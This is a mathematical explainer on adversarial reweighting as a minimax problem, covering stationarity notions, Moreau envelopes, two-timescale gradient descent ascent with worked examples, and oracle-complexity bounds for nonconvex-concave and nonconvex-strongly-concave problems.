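# Nonconvex-strongly concave and nonconvex-concave minimax problems, and entropic regularisation over the simplex

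## What is an adversarial reweighting problem, and what counts as solving it?

Adversarial reweighting is a way of training a machine-learning model for its worst case instead of its average case. Training adjusts the model's parameters, a long vector x, to make losses small. A loss ℓ_i(x) is a number that measures how badly the model does on one example, one group of examples or one task. Ordinary training minimises the average of the n losses, and an average can look healthy while a few of its terms stay very bad. Adversarial reweighting adds an opponent, who spreads one unit of weight over the losses so as to make the weighted sum as large as possible. The model then has to do well against those weights:

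min over x, max over q, of Σ q_i ℓ_i(x).

The vector q ranges over the probability simplex, the set of weight vectors whose entries are nonnegative and sum to 1. For three losses the simplex is a triangle, and at each corner all the weight is on a single loss.

The opponent does best by putting all the weight on the largest loss. The weights are nonnegative and add up to 1, so the weighted sum is an average of the losses and cannot exceed the largest one. The model is therefore minimising max_i ℓ_i(x). *Efficient Algorithms for Smooth Minimax Optimization* (Thekumparampil, Jain and colleagues, 2019) uses the same identity in the other direction, to turn the problem of minimising the largest of m functions into a min-max problem. Keeping q in the problem is useful because the weighted sum is smooth in x and q whenever the losses are smooth, while the largest loss generally isn't, and because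 there is a large body of theory on min-max problems. Much of that theory depends on whether the objective curves downward in the opponent's variable or can be flat. In reweighting the objective is linear in q, which is the harder case. A KL penalty on uneven weights makes it curve downward, which is easier to handle, but changes the objective.

### Three instances

Statisticians call the general idea distributionally robust optimisation. The model should do well under every data distribution in some set, and the opponent picks the distribution. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), the opponent may choose any mixture of the groups in the training data. The expected loss under a mixture is linear in the mixing weights, and a linear function on a simplex has a maximum at a corner, so the objective equals the expected loss of the worst group. A model that does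 well on this objective should still do well when the group proportions change.

The same problem appears with tasks in place of groups. In *Multi-Task GRPO*, Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026) train one language model on several kinds of reasoning problem by reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers. In its strictest version, their objective is to maximise the weighted sum of task rewards under the least favourable weights. This is the min-max problem above, with ℓ_i equal to minus the reward on task i.

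A third instance gives more weight to hard examples. Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, sort training prompts into bins by how often the model has recently produced at least one correct answer in eight tries, and let the opponent weight the bins. Earlier methods also weight examples by difficulty. Boosting and hard-example mining raise the weight of misclassified or high-loss examples, and the focal loss lowers the weight of examples that the model already classifies well. Prompts move between bins as the model improves, so the losses ℓ_i are fixed functions only within a training step. A min-max problem with fixed losses therefore describes each step better than it describes the whole run.

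The two language-model papers base the opponent's weights on different quantities, and the choice matters because guarantees about the optimisation don't correct a badly chosen ℓ_i. Both train with GRPO, which scores each sampled answer relative to the other answers to the same prompt. Ramesh and colleagues point out that the GRPO loss can be zero both when every sampled answer is wrong and when every one is right, so they give the opponent the true reward instead. Panaganti and colleagues weight their bins by the GRPO surrogate loss, which seems open to that objection.

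### The general problem and its vocabulary

All three instances belong to the form

min over x, max over y in Y, of f(x,y),

where Y is a convex, bounded set of diameter D. In reweighting, y is the weight vector q, Y is the simplex, and D is √2, the distance between two corners. The function f may be nonconvex in x, as it is for any neural network, but it is concave in y.

Three constants describe f. The first is the Lipschitz constant L of its gradient, which limits how fast the gradient can change:

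‖∇f(x,y) − ∇f(x′,y′)‖ ≤ L‖(x − x′, y − y′)‖.

Roughly, f curves by at most L in any direction, up or down. For a weighted sum of losses, L must account for the curvature of each loss and for how the x-gradient Σ q_i ∇ℓ_i(x) changes with the weights. The size of the individual loss gradients, which a constant G bounds, controls this change.

The second constant, μ, measures the downward curvature in y. The function is μ-strongly concave in y if, for all y and y′ in Y,

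f(x,y′) ≤ f(x,y) + ⟨∇_y f(x,y), y′ − y⟩ − (μ/2)‖y′ − y‖².

With μ = 0 the inequality is ordinary concavity, which means the function lies on or below its tangent planes. With μ > 0 the function must fall away from them at least as fast as a parabola. The third constant is the condition number κ = L/μ, the ratio of the greatest to the least curvature, which is large when the opponent's problem is nearly flat in some direction. The standard abbreviations for the two cases are NC-SC (nonconvex in x, strongly concave in y) and NC-C (nonconvex in x, merely concave in y). Plain reweighting is NC-C because Σ q_i ℓ_i(x) is linear in q and so has no curvature in q.

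The value function Φ(x) = max over y of f(x,y) is the worst-case value of f at x. For reweighting, it is the largest loss. Minimising Φ over x is the original minimax problem written without the adversary's variable y.

Theorists measure how much work an algorithm does by counting its queries to an oracle. In *Optimal Deterministic First-Order Oracle Complexity for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization*, Pan, Zheng and Li (2026) use a first-order oracle, which takes a pair (x,y) and returns f(x,y) and its gradients in x and y. They define a class of functions by L, D and the initial gap Δ = Φ(x₀) − inf Φ. The oracle complexity of the class is the number of queries that the best algorithm needs on the function in the class that is worst for it.

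Exact gradients take a lot of computation when n is large, so practical methods use random estimates. Lin, Jin and Jordan (2025), in *Two-Timescale Gradient Descent Ascent Algorithms for Nonconvex Minimax Optimization*, state the usual assumption that the estimate is right on average and that its variance, the mean squared distance from the true gradient, is at most σ². Reweighting satisfies this for both players, but the variance can be much larger for q. To estimate the x-gradient, one can draw an index i with probability q_i and return ∇ℓ_i(x), which requires computing one loss gradient and has variance at most G². The q-gradient is the list of all n losses. To estimate it, one can draw i uniformly and return n·ℓ_i(x) in position i, with zeros elsewhere. This is right on average, but its variance is around n² if the losses are around 1.

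A complexity of O(ε⁻²) is at most a constant times ε⁻², where ε is the target accuracy, so making ε ten times smaller multiplies the bound by a hundred. A complexity of Ω(ε⁻²) is at least a constant times ε⁻², and Θ(ε⁻²) means that both bounds hold. A tilde over the O also hides logarithmic factors. Papers differ in what else the constant may hide. Lin and colleagues let it hide only pure numbers, so L, D and κ stay visible. Zhang, Xu and So (2026), in *A Single-Loop Method with Optimal Leading-Order Oracle Complexity*, also hide smoothness, domain and starting-point quantities when they survey earlier work. Two bounds with the same power of ε can therefore differ greatly in practice. An Ω bound concerns the hardest function in a class, so a particular problem in the class may be easier.

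### Why the target is a stationary point

With a single loss, the opponent has no choice, and the min-max problem becomes ordinary nonconvex minimisation, which is already NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every instance in time that grows only polynomially with its size, and most computer scientists expect that none exists. Lin, Jin and Jordan (2020) observe in *On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems* that finding the global minimum of Φ is NP-hard even though one can solve the concave maximisation over y efficiently.

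Nonconvexity also removes the standard test of whether an algorithm has finished. If f is convex in x and concave in y, a classical theorem of Sion says that min-max equals max-min, so the order of play makes no difference. An algorithm can then compare the values of f under each player's best reply, and a gap of zero proves that it has finished. Without convexity, the gap may stay positive. For example, consider the losses ℓ_1(x) = 2x − x² and ℓ_2(x) = 1 − x² on the interval from 0 to 1. The larger of the two is smallest at x = 1/2, where both equal 3/4, so min-max is 3/4. If the opponent chooses the weights first, the weighted loss is concave in x, so the model's best reply is an endpoint. The loss is q_2 at x = 0 and q_1 at x = 1, and the smaller of these is at most 1/2, with equality when the weights are equal. Max-min is therefore 1/2, and a gap of at least 1/4 remains even at the best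 x. Thekumparampil and colleagues add that often only one of the two orders matters in an application. In reweighting, that order is min-max, because the opponent should react to the model.

The usual substitute is a stationary point, where no small step lowers the objective to first order. For a differentiable Φ, this means ∇Φ(x) = 0, and an ε-stationary point has ‖∇Φ(x)‖ ≤ ε. Every local minimum in the interior of the domain is stationary, but so are saddle points and local maxima. Finding a stationary point is therefore a weaker goal than finding a local minimum, but gradient methods provably reach it.

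### Kinks, weak convexity and the Moreau envelope

This definition fails in the NC-C case because Φ need not be differentiable. For example, let f(x,y) = xy, with x a real number and y in [−1,1]. The opponent picks y = 1 when x is positive and y = −1 when x is negative, so Φ(x) = |x|, which has a kink at zero. This is a reweighting problem with losses x and −x, where y = q_1 − q_2. The kink occurs where the two losses are equal, because the best weights jump there from one corner of the simplex to the other.

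The jump occurs in real training runs. When Ramesh and colleagues optimised strictly for the worst task, the weight on the currently worst task rose quickly towards 1 and stayed there until another task became worse. Countdown, an arithmetic-puzzle task, received almost no weight after the early steps.

However, Φ can only have V-shaped kinks like that of |x|, not upside-down ones like that of −|x|, and this restriction makes the theory possible. It holds because Φ is L-weakly convex, meaning that Φ(x) + (L/2)‖x‖² is convex. Zhang and colleagues give a short argument for this. For each fixed y, the function f(·,y) curves downward by at most L, so f(x,y) + (L/2)‖x‖² is convex in x. Taking the maximum over y preserves convexity and gives Φ(x) + (L/2)‖x‖².

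At a V-shaped kink, a function has a set of subgradients instead of a single gradient. For |x| at zero, these are all the slopes between −1 and 1. Calling x nearly stationary when Φ has a subgradient of size at most ε there is too strict, as Lin and colleagues show with |x|. The slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero, so for any ε below 1 the only nearly stationary point is the exact minimiser. The point x = 0.0001 fails by as much as x = 1000. This makes the definition useless for an iterative method, which may get very close to the minimiser without reaching it exactly.

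The Moreau envelope fixes this by testing for a stationary point nearby. Write

M(x) = min over z of Φ(z) + L‖z − x‖².

The minimisation looks for a point z that has a low value of Φ without straying far from x. Weak convexity does the work here: the quadratic term has curvature 2L, which outweighs the at most L of downward curvature in Φ, so the sum is strongly convex in z and has exactly one minimiser, x̂. The envelope is then differentiable, with gradient

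∇M(x) = 2L(x − x̂).

At x̂ the sum has a zero subgradient, so 2L(x − x̂) is a subgradient of Φ at x̂. If the envelope's gradient at x has size ε, then x lies within ε/(2L) of x̂, and Φ has a subgradient no larger than ε at x̂. The envelope also has the same minimisers as Φ.

### Optimisation stationarity and game stationarity

A point x is ε-optimisation-stationary if ‖∇M(x)‖ ≤ ε. This condition depends only on x and the worst-case objective Φ. For a randomised method, *Single-Loop Stochastic Projected Damped Extragradient Methods for Nonconvex--(Strongly) Concave Minimax Optimization* (2026) requires the average of ‖∇M(x)‖² over the method's randomness to be at most ε². Under this guarantee, ‖∇M(x)‖ may exceed ε in some runs, but it exceeds 2ε with probability at most 1/4.

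Game stationarity tests whether either player at a pair (x,y) could gain by a small move while the other stays fixed. If x has no constraints, the model's condition is ‖∇_x f(x,y)‖ ≤ ε. The opponent must keep y inside Y, so its condition ignores any part of ∇_y f(x,y) that points out of Y and requires the rest to have length at most ε. Zhang and colleagues combine the two lengths into one residual, the square root of the sum of their squares. Pan and colleagues bound each length separately, which changes ε by at most a factor of √2.

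For reweighting with ε = 0, the opponent's condition holds when q puts weight only on losses equal to the maximum. The model's condition holds when the weighted loss gradients cancel, Σ q_i ∇ℓ_i(x) = 0. These conditions do not guarantee that x is a good reply to q. In the earlier example with losses 2x − x² and 1 − x², the point x = 1/2 with equal weights meets both conditions exactly, but it maximises the weighted loss, 1/2 + x − x².

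Both notions are easy to compute for f(x,y) = xy at x = 0.01, where L = 1.

- **The slope of Φ.** Φ(0.01) = 0.01, and the slope there is 1. The ordinary gradient test rejects the point, although it is a hundredth away from the minimiser.
- **Optimisation stationarity.** The minimiser of |z| + (z − 0.01)² is z = 0, so x̂ = 0 and ∇M(0.01) = 2 × 0.01 = 0.02. For |x| ≤ 1/2 the envelope is simply the parabola x², and further out it becomes |x| − 1/4.
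- **Game stationarity.** The gradients are ∇_x f = y and ∇_y f = x. With y = 0 the residual is 0.01. With y = 1, the opponent's best reply, the opponent has nothing left to gain, but the x-gradient is 1, and so is the residual.

So x = 0.01 is optimisation-stationary for any ε from 0.02 upwards, but whether it is game-stationary depends on the y paired with it. The same is true at the exact solution, x = 0. Li, Zhu and So (2022) use this function in *Nonsmooth Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization* to show that (0,0) is the only exactly game-stationary pair, although every y in [−1,1] is a best reply to x = 0. Only y = 0, which puts equal weight on the two losses, makes the x-gradient vanish.

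*Proximal Gradient Descent Ascent Methods for Nonsmooth Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems* (2025) proves that, at ε = 0, x is optimisation-stationary exactly when some y makes the pair (x, y) game-stationary. For positive ε, the two directions of this result no longer behave the same way.

Optimisation stationarity implies game stationarity with almost no loss of accuracy. The problem that defines the envelope, min over z, max over y, of f(z,y) + L‖z − x‖², is convex in z and concave in y, so it has a saddle point (x̂, ŷ). At this point, ŷ is a best reply to x̂ and ∇_x f(x̂, ŷ) = ∇M(x). If ‖∇M(x)‖ ≤ ε, then (x̂, ŷ) is ε-game-stationary. When x is unconstrained, moving from x̂ back to x changes the gradient by at most ε/2, so (x, ŷ) has a residual of at most 1.5ε. In the example, ŷ is 0.02.

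The other direction costs a square root. Li and colleagues proved that when f is merely concave in y, an ε-game-stationary pair guarantees only that x is O(√ε)-optimisation-stationary. The reason is that a small gradient in y limits how much value the opponent is missing, and value is a weak control on slope. If the residual is ε, no move inside Y can gain more than εD, so Φ(x) ≤ f(x,y) + εD. Let d be the distance from x to x̂. The function Φ(z) + L‖z − x‖² has curvature at least L, so it falls by at least (L/2)d² on the way from x to x̂. It also lies above f(z,y) + L‖z − x‖², which starts from f(x,y) with slope at most ε and has curvature at least L too, so at x̂ it cannot be lower than f(x,y) − εd + (L/2)d². Putting these together gives Ld² ≤ εD + εd, and since ‖∇M(x)‖ = 2Ld,

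‖∇M(x)‖ ≤ 2ε + 2√(LDε).

The square root dominates for small ε, and it is not an artefact of the proof. Suppose the two losses are 0 and x²/2, with |x| ≤ 1, and the opponent mistakenly puts all the weight on the first. The x-gradient is then zero, and the opponent could gain only x²/2 by moving the weight to the second. At x = 0.1 the game residual is 0.005, while the envelope gradient, computed with L = 2, is 0.08. At x = 0.01 the residual is 100 times smaller, at 0.00005, but the envelope gradient is only 10 times smaller, at 0.008.

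Lin and colleagues show that in the NC-SC case, a game-stationary pair at accuracy ε/(2κ) gives ‖∇Φ(x)‖ ≤ 2ε, so strong concavity replaces the square-root loss in accuracy with a factor of order κ.

For reweighting, optimisation stationarity is closer to what a user wants, since the user keeps x and discards the weights after training. Game stationarity is easier to check because it needs only the gradients at the current pair, whereas computing ∇M(x) requires solving another minimisation problem. Pan and colleagues proved that game stationarity also takes less computation to reach at the same ε. However, it gives a weaker guarantee about the largest loss at that ε.

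## Why does strong concavity in the inner problem make the outer problem easier?

To lower Φ, the model has to know which way Φ slopes, and that depends on how the opponent would reply. If f is μ-strongly concave in y, the opponent has exactly one best reply, the reply changes gradually as x changes, and a moderate number of gradient steps finds it. If f is only concave, all of this can fail. The function

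f(x,y) = xy − (μ/2)y², with x a real number and y in [−1,1],

is small enough to show both cases by hand. With μ = 0 it is the earlier two-loss example, where y = q_1 − q_2. A positive μ charges the opponent for uneven weights.

### The best reply is unique and moves gradually

Let y*(x) be a maximiser of f(x,y) over y in Y. It is the only one. If two different points both reached the maximum, strong concavity would make the value at their midpoint exceed that maximum by at least μ/8 times the squared distance between them. But the midpoint lies in Y because Y is convex, so its value cannot exceed the maximum.

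How far does it move when x moves? Lin and colleagues prove the bound by comparing two slopes. Take x_1 and x_2 with best replies y_1 and y_2. Fix the model at x_1 and walk in a straight line from y_2 to y_1. The slope of f(x_1,·) along the walk falls by at least μ per unit of distance. On arrival it still isn't negative, since otherwise turning back would be uphill and y_1 would not be the best reply. So at the start of the walk, at y_2, the slope is at least μ‖y_1 − y_2‖. Now put the model at x_2 instead. There y_2 is the best reply, so the same slope at the same point is at most zero. Moving the model from x_2 to x_1 changes the y-gradient by at most L‖x_1 − x_2‖, which must cover the difference. Hence μ‖y_1 − y_2‖ ≤ L‖x_1 − x_2‖, or

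‖y*(x_1) − y*(x_2)‖ ≤ κ‖x_1 − x_2‖.

In the example, the y-derivative x − μy is zero at y = x/μ, so y*(x) is x/μ clipped to [−1, 1]. With μ = 0.1, the best replies to x = 0.01 and x = −0.01 are 0.1 and −0.1, so the opponent's weights on the two losses change from 55:45 to 45:55. L is about 1.05 and κ about 10.5, and y* changes 10 times as fast as x, so the bound is nearly tight. With μ = 0, the best replies to the same two points are 1 and −1, and all the weight moves from one loss to the other.

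### The worst case has a gradient

Because the best reply is unique, Φ is differentiable, and

∇Φ(x) = ∇_x f(x, y*(x)).

This is Danskin's theorem, named after J. M. Danskin, who published a book on max-min problems in weapons allocation in 1967. The formula is convenient because it contains no derivative of y*. We can differentiate f in x with y held fixed at y*, even though y* depends on x.

A squeeze explains why this is allowed. Let the model take a small step h. The opponent can always keep the old reply, so Φ(x+h) is at least f(x+h, y*(x)), which is Φ(x) + ⟨∇_x f(x, y*(x)), h⟩ up to an error of order ‖h‖². In the other direction, the new reply y*(x+h) was already available at x, so Φ(x) ≥ f(x, y*(x+h)), and Φ rises by at most

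⟨∇_x f(x, y*(x+h)), h⟩ + (L/2)‖h‖².

The new reply y*(x + h) lies within κ‖h‖ of the old reply y*(x), so replacing one with the other changes the inner product by at most Lκ‖h‖². The two bounds therefore agree to first order, and their common slope is the gradient of the outer objective. The second bound needs y* to be continuous, so the argument fails where the weights jump.

The gradient of Φ is also Lipschitz, with constant L(1 + κ). Between x and x′, the gradient ∇_x f changes by at most L‖x − x′‖ because x changes, and by at most Lκ‖x − x′‖ because the maximiser y*(x) changes with it. Zhang, Wu and Yang (2026), in *Tight Lower Bounds for Stochastic Nonconvex-Strongly-Concave Minimax Optimization*, note that this holds even when Y is the whole space, so Y need not be bounded.

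The two directions of curvature behave differently. Φ remains L-weakly convex, so it never curves downward by more than L, however small μ is. Only the upward curvature can reach L(1 + κ). Where f has second derivatives and y*(x) lies in the interior of Y, there is an exact formula, which Li, Farnia and colleagues (2022), in *On Convergence of Gradient Descent Ascent*, use near a solution. Let C be the matrix of second derivatives of f in x, let −A be the one in y, and let B hold the mixed derivatives. The second-derivative matrix of Φ is then

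C + B A⁻¹ Bᵀ.

The added term is never negative, because it is what the opponent gains by adjusting. It is at most L²/μ = κL, and this bound is where the condition number κ = L/μ comes from. As μ shrinks toward zero, the term grows without limit and the curve approaches a V.

In the example, substituting y* gives

Φ(x) = x²/(2μ) if |x| ≤ μ, and |x| − μ/2 otherwise.

This is the Huber function from statistics. With μ = 0.1 it is 5x² for |x| ≤ 0.1 and linear beyond that, and its greatest curvature is 1/μ = 10, compared with a general bound of about 12. With μ = 1/2 it is exactly the Moreau envelope of |x| for L = 1, so in this example penalising the opponent gives the same smoothing as the envelope, which searches for a nearby point. The penalty also lowers Φ by up to μ/2 below the original |x|.

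The test ‖∇Φ(x)‖ ≤ ε for approximate stationarity works again. At x = 0.01 the Huber function has slope 0.1, while |x| has slope 1, and the Huber slope keeps falling as x approaches zero. An algorithm that could compute y*(x) exactly could therefore run ordinary gradient descent on the smooth function Φ, with a safe step size of about 1/(L(1 + κ)).

### An approximate reply gives an approximate gradient

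In practice the algorithm holds some y that isn't quite y*(x). Since ∇Φ(x) is ∇_x f at the best reply, the Lipschitz bound on the gradient gives

‖∇_x f(x,y) − ∇Φ(x)‖ ≤ L‖y − y*(x)‖.

The error in the model's update direction is at most a constant times the error in the weights, so it is enough to bring y near y*(x).

Gradient ascent does this quickly. Let g = ∇_y f(x,y), and let y⁺ be the result of one ascent step of length 1/L, that is, the point of Y nearest to y + g/L. Strong concavity bounds f(x, y*) from above in terms of g, and smoothness bounds f(x, y⁺) from below in terms of the same g. Because y* is at least as good as y⁺, the two bounds together give

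⟨g, y* − y⁺⟩ ≥ (μ/2)‖y − y*‖² − (L/2)‖y⁺ − y‖².

Since y⁺ is the nearest point of Y to y + g/L, the left side is at most L⟨y⁺ − y, y* − y⁺⟩, which equals

(L/2)(‖y − y*‖² − ‖y⁺ − y*‖² − ‖y⁺ − y‖²).

The terms in ‖y⁺ − y‖² cancel, and what remains is

‖y⁺ − y*‖² ≤ (1 − 1/κ)‖y − y*‖².

Every step removes at least a fixed fraction of the squared distance to the inner maximiser, so cutting the distance by a factor of ten takes at most about 4.6κ steps, whether it starts at 1 or 0.001. For the example with μ = 0.1, this bound is 46 steps. The actual number is 22, because on a quadratic the distance itself, not just its square, shrinks by the factor 1 − 1/κ at each step.

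### Why one ascent step per model step is enough

A simple algorithm runs ascent on y before every model step until y is close to y*(x), and then treats ∇_x f(x,y) as the gradient of Φ. This works, but it wastes most of the inner ascent steps, because if the model has barely changed since the last step, the previous y is still close to y*(x).

Two-timescale gradient descent ascent takes one ascent step of length 1/L and one model step of a much smaller length η. Let e_t be the distance from y_t to y*(x_t). The ascent step multiplies the distance to the old target by at most √(1 − 1/κ), which is at most 1 − 1/(2κ). Then the target moves, by at most κ times the length of the model step. That length is η‖∇_x f(x_t, y_t)‖, and the gradient in it differs from ∇Φ(x_t) by at most L·e_t. So

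e_{t+1} ≤ (1 − 1/(2κ) + κηL) e_t + κη‖∇Φ(x_t)‖.

The error shrinks only if κηL is smaller than 1/(2κ), which means η < 1/(2κ²L). One factor of κ appears because the target can move up to κ times as fast as the model, and the other because an ascent step removes only about a 1/κ share of the error. This argument requires both factors, so the model step must be smaller than the opponent's by a factor of order κ².

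With η = 1/(16κ²L), the bracket becomes 1 − 7/(16κ). If the gradient of Φ stays at size g for a while, e_t settles at no more than g/(7L). The model then descends on Φ with an error in its direction of at most g/7, a seventh of the gradient's length.

The gradient doesn't stay constant, of course, so the full proof adds up squared errors over the whole run. Lin and colleagues use the step 1/(16(κ+1)²L) and show that one model step changes Φ by at most

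−(7η/16)‖∇Φ(x_t)‖² + (9η/16)L²e_t².

Their recursion for e_t² has the same shape as the one above. Each time the model moves, it adds an error that decays geometrically, so the error's total effect over later steps is limited. Summed over all steps, these errors cancel about 8 per cent of the guaranteed decrease. The error in the starting weights adds a single term proportional to D². The average of ‖∇Φ(x_t)‖² over T steps then falls in proportion to κ²/T. With noisy gradients, the recursion also has a noise term, which larger batches reduce.

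This guarantee covers an iterate drawn at random from the run, not the last one. Lin and colleagues remark that practitioners usually stop when the learning curve flattens and keep the last iterate.

The nested loop solves the inner problem accurately before each outer step, so its outer steps can be of order 1/(κL), κ times longer than the single loop's. But each outer step then needs on the order of κ ascent steps, times a logarithmic factor. The total work is therefore about the same, though the single loop avoids the logarithmic factor and the need to decide when the inner loop has run long enough.

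Lin and colleagues made nearly this comparison in a 2020 experiment. They trained image classifiers to withstand perturbed inputs, with a penalty on the perturbation large enough for the inner problem to count as strongly concave in the theory. One method took 20 ascent steps per model step, with both step sizes at 0.001. The other took one ascent step per model step and cut the model's step size by a factor of 20, to 0.00005. The single-step method reached better test accuracy for the same running time on all three datasets, most clearly on CIFAR-10. A ratio of 20 would equal κ² only for κ around 4.5, and a neural network's κ is probably larger, so the experiment supports using unequal steps more than it supports the exact ratio.

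### How much smaller must the model step be?

The proof shows that a step-size ratio of order κ² is enough, and the example suggests that a smaller ratio would do. Near the solution, where y doesn't touch ±1, each step multiplies the pair (x, y) by a fixed 2×2 matrix. For any opponent step up to 1/L, the pair converges exactly when the model step is below μ. With μ = 0.1 and an opponent step of 1/L, the ratio must therefore exceed a threshold just under 10, which is close to κ. The step size in the theorem gives a ratio of about 2,100.

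Li and colleagues show that κ is the right threshold near a solution in general. They study points where f curves strictly downward in y and Φ curves strictly upward in x. Starting close enough to such a point, descent ascent converges if the opponent's step is at least 2κ times the model's, and the 2 can be any constant above 1. With a ratio of κ or less it can fail, however small the steps are. Their example of failure is

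f(x,y) = Lxy − (L/2)x² − (μ/2)y².

For a fixed y, this function falls without limit as x moves away from zero. Maximising over y gives Φ(x) = (κ − 1)(L/2)x², which has its minimum at zero. The updates to x push it outward at a rate set by L, and the updates to y correct this at a rate set by μ times the ratio of y's step size to x's. If that ratio is no more than κ, the correction is too slow for x to converge to zero.

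This leaves a gap between κ, which is necessary, and κ², which is sufficient from any starting point. Ha (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent is Suboptimal for Nonconvex-PŁ Min-Max Games*, closes it for a wider class of problems. The class replaces strong concavity by the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PŁ) inequality,

½‖∇_y f(x,y)‖² ≥ μ(Φ(x) − f(x,y)),

under which the opponent can be far below the maximum only where the slope is steep. Gradient ascent still converges geometrically under this condition, but the inner objective need not be concave and may have many maximisers. Ha proves that if the ratio is below a small constant times κ², some problem in this class traps the algorithm in a cycle around the solution. The gradient of Φ then never becomes small, even with exact gradients. The trap relies on an inner objective that satisfies only the PŁ inequality, so the result doesn't settle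 whether a ratio nearer κ would do for strongly concave problems from any start.

### What goes wrong when the inner problem is only concave

In reweighting, the best reply jumps between corners of the simplex wherever two losses tie for the largest. No finite κ can bound this movement, so the distance from y to the best reply is no longer useful to track. At a tie the best reply is not unique, and each one gives its own subgradient of Φ.

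Without strong concavity, a nearly optimal y can also give a poor gradient for x. For f = xy at x = 0.01, choosing y = 0 falls only 0.01 short of the maximum value, but the gradient in x is zero. Strong concavity prevents this because any y with a nearly optimal value must be close to y*.

Inner convergence slows down as well. With μ = 0, the calculation that gave geometric shrinkage leaves only

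f(x, y*) − f(x, y⁺) ≤ (L/2)(‖y − y*‖² − ‖y⁺ − y*‖²).

Summing this inequality over T ascent steps at a fixed x cancels the intermediate distances, and since the value never falls, the final gap is at most LD²/(2T). Under this bound, making the gap ten times smaller takes ten times as many steps, whereas with strong concavity it took only a fixed number of extra steps. Convergence can be this slow in practice. For f = xy with x = 1/T, an opponent that starts at y = −1 and takes T ascent steps with step size 1 reaches only y = 0, which leaves a gap of 1/T. The gradient in y is x, so the opponent moves more slowly when the difference between the losses is smaller.

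Lin and colleagues repair the argument by tracking the gap in value, Φ(x_t) − f(x_t, y_t), instead of the distance. This gap still changes slowly, because Φ changes by at most G per unit of movement in x. They divide the run into blocks and compare every y_t in a block with the best reply at the block's start. Keeping that reply fixed lets the distances still cancel, but it adds an error that depends on how far the model has moved since the block began. The error has to be small compared with the target accuracy, which forces the model step down to order ε⁴/(L³G²D²). With strong concavity, the step depended only on L and κ, so a user who wanted more accuracy could just run longer, whereas here a smaller ε also requires a smaller step.

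### Equal steps on xy go round in circles

The plainest version of descent ascent gives both players the same step η. On f = xy, without the limits on y, one step sends (x,y) to (x − ηy, y + ηx). The squared distance from the solution (0,0) becomes

(x − ηy)² + (y + ηx)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²).

The pair (x, y) circles the solution and moves slightly outward at every step. With η = 0.1 it turns about 5.7 degrees per step, so a lap takes 63 steps, and each lap is 37 per cent wider than the last. Starting from x = 0.5 and y = 0, y reaches the edge of [−1,1] after about 140 steps. The limits on y then stop the growth, but the pair keeps circling, with x swinging between roughly −1.1 and 1.1. Because x crosses 0 twice per lap without settling there, the worst-case loss |x| keeps returning to more than twice its starting value.

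This happens because the weights lag behind the losses. They build up on whichever loss has been larger for a while, and the model adjusts to them. By the time the weights shift back, the model has overshot and made the other loss larger.

A curvature penalty works like friction. As the step size goes to zero, descent ascent on xy − (μ/2)y² follows the equation

x″ + μx′ + x = 0,

which describes a spring with a damping coefficient of μ. Ha derives the same kind of damped equation for a two-dimensional version. With μ = 0 the spring swings for ever. For finite equal steps the damping has to outweigh the outward push, and it does so only if η < μ. With μ = 0.1 and η = 0.1 the two effects cancel exactly, and near the solution the pair neither spirals in nor out.

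If f is strongly convex in x as well, equal steps converge geometrically, whereas they diverge on bilinear functions such as xy (Mahdavinia, Deng and colleagues, 2022, *Tight Analysis of Extra-gradient and Optimistic Gradient Methods For Nonconvex Minimax Problems*). Even in the strongly convex case, the best rate for constant, positive, equal step sizes is slow, at κ² log(1/ε) steps (*Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge*, 2025). A neural network's loss has no such convexity, so this case helps little with reweighting.

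Better update rules can stop the cycling without any penalty. The extragradient method takes a trial step, computes the gradients there, and uses them to take the real step from the original point. On unconstrained xy, this multiplies the squared distance to the origin by 1 − η² + η⁴, so the iterates converge for any η below 1. But the model still needs to move slowly. In the nonconvex-strongly concave case, Mahdavinia and colleagues prove convergence for extragradient with a model step of 1/(75κ²L) and an opponent step of 1/(4L), so the ratio is again of order κ².

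Suppose that on xy with no penalty, the opponent's step is 0.1 and the model's is 0.001. The pair (x, y) still circles, but its path is only √(0.001/0.1) = 0.1 times as wide in x as in y. So x slides down to zero and then swings within about 0.1 of it, while y keeps travelling between −1 and 1. The envelope gradient at such an x is at most about 0.2, so x is nearly stationary although y never settles. Lin and colleagues point out that their proof for the merely concave case allows y to change a great deal while x stays close to a stationary point. Halving the swing in x requires a model step four times smaller, so here the ratio of the opponent's step to the model's has to grow like 1/ε². Adding the penalty with μ = 0.1 brings both x and y to rest at zero with the same step sizes.

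## How many gradient evaluations does each kind of problem need?

When the objective is strongly concave in the maximisation variable, the worst-case function is smooth and the inner maximisation can be solved quickly. Oracle complexity is the number of gradient evaluations needed to reach a given accuracy, so we can use it to measure how much work strong concavity saves. An algorithm with a proven guarantee gives an upper bound on this number, and a function on which every algorithm in some class is slow gives a lower bound.

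The table lists the best-known bounds, showing only their dependence on ε and κ, with ordinary nonconvex minimisation as the baseline. As before, stochastic gradients have variance at most σ². Variance-reduction methods need a stronger, mean-square smooth oracle, which lets an algorithm evaluate the same random sample at several points. The resulting gradients at any two points differ, in root mean square, by at most L times the distance between the points. The last column gives each bound for ε = 0.01 and κ = 10, with every other quantity set to 1 and constants ignored.

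| Problem and target | Gradients | Upper bound | Lower bound | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimisation | exact | ε⁻² | ε⁻² | 10⁴ |
| Minimisation | stochastic | ε⁻⁴ | ε⁻⁴ | 10⁸ |
| Minimisation | mean-square smooth | ε⁻³ | ε⁻³ | 10⁶ |
| NC-SC, optimisation stationarity | exact | √κ ε⁻² | √κ ε⁻² | 3 × 10⁴ |
| NC-SC, optimisation stationarity | stochastic | κ ε⁻⁴ | κ ε⁻⁴ | 10⁹ |
| NC-SC, optimisation stationarity | mean-square smooth | κ^(3/2) ε⁻³ | κ^(3/2) ε⁻³ | 3 × 10⁷ |
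| NC-C, optimisation stationarity | exact | ε⁻³ | ε⁻³ | 10⁶ |
| NC-C, optimisation stationarity | stochastic | ε⁻⁶ | ε⁻⁶ | 10¹² |
| NC-C, optimisation stationarity | mean-square smooth | ε⁻⁶ | ε⁻⁶ | 10¹² |
| NC-C, game stationarity | exact | ε^(−5/2) | ε^(−5/2) | 10⁵ |
| NC-C, game stationarity | stochastic | ε⁻⁵ | ε⁻⁴ | 10⁸ to 10¹⁰ |
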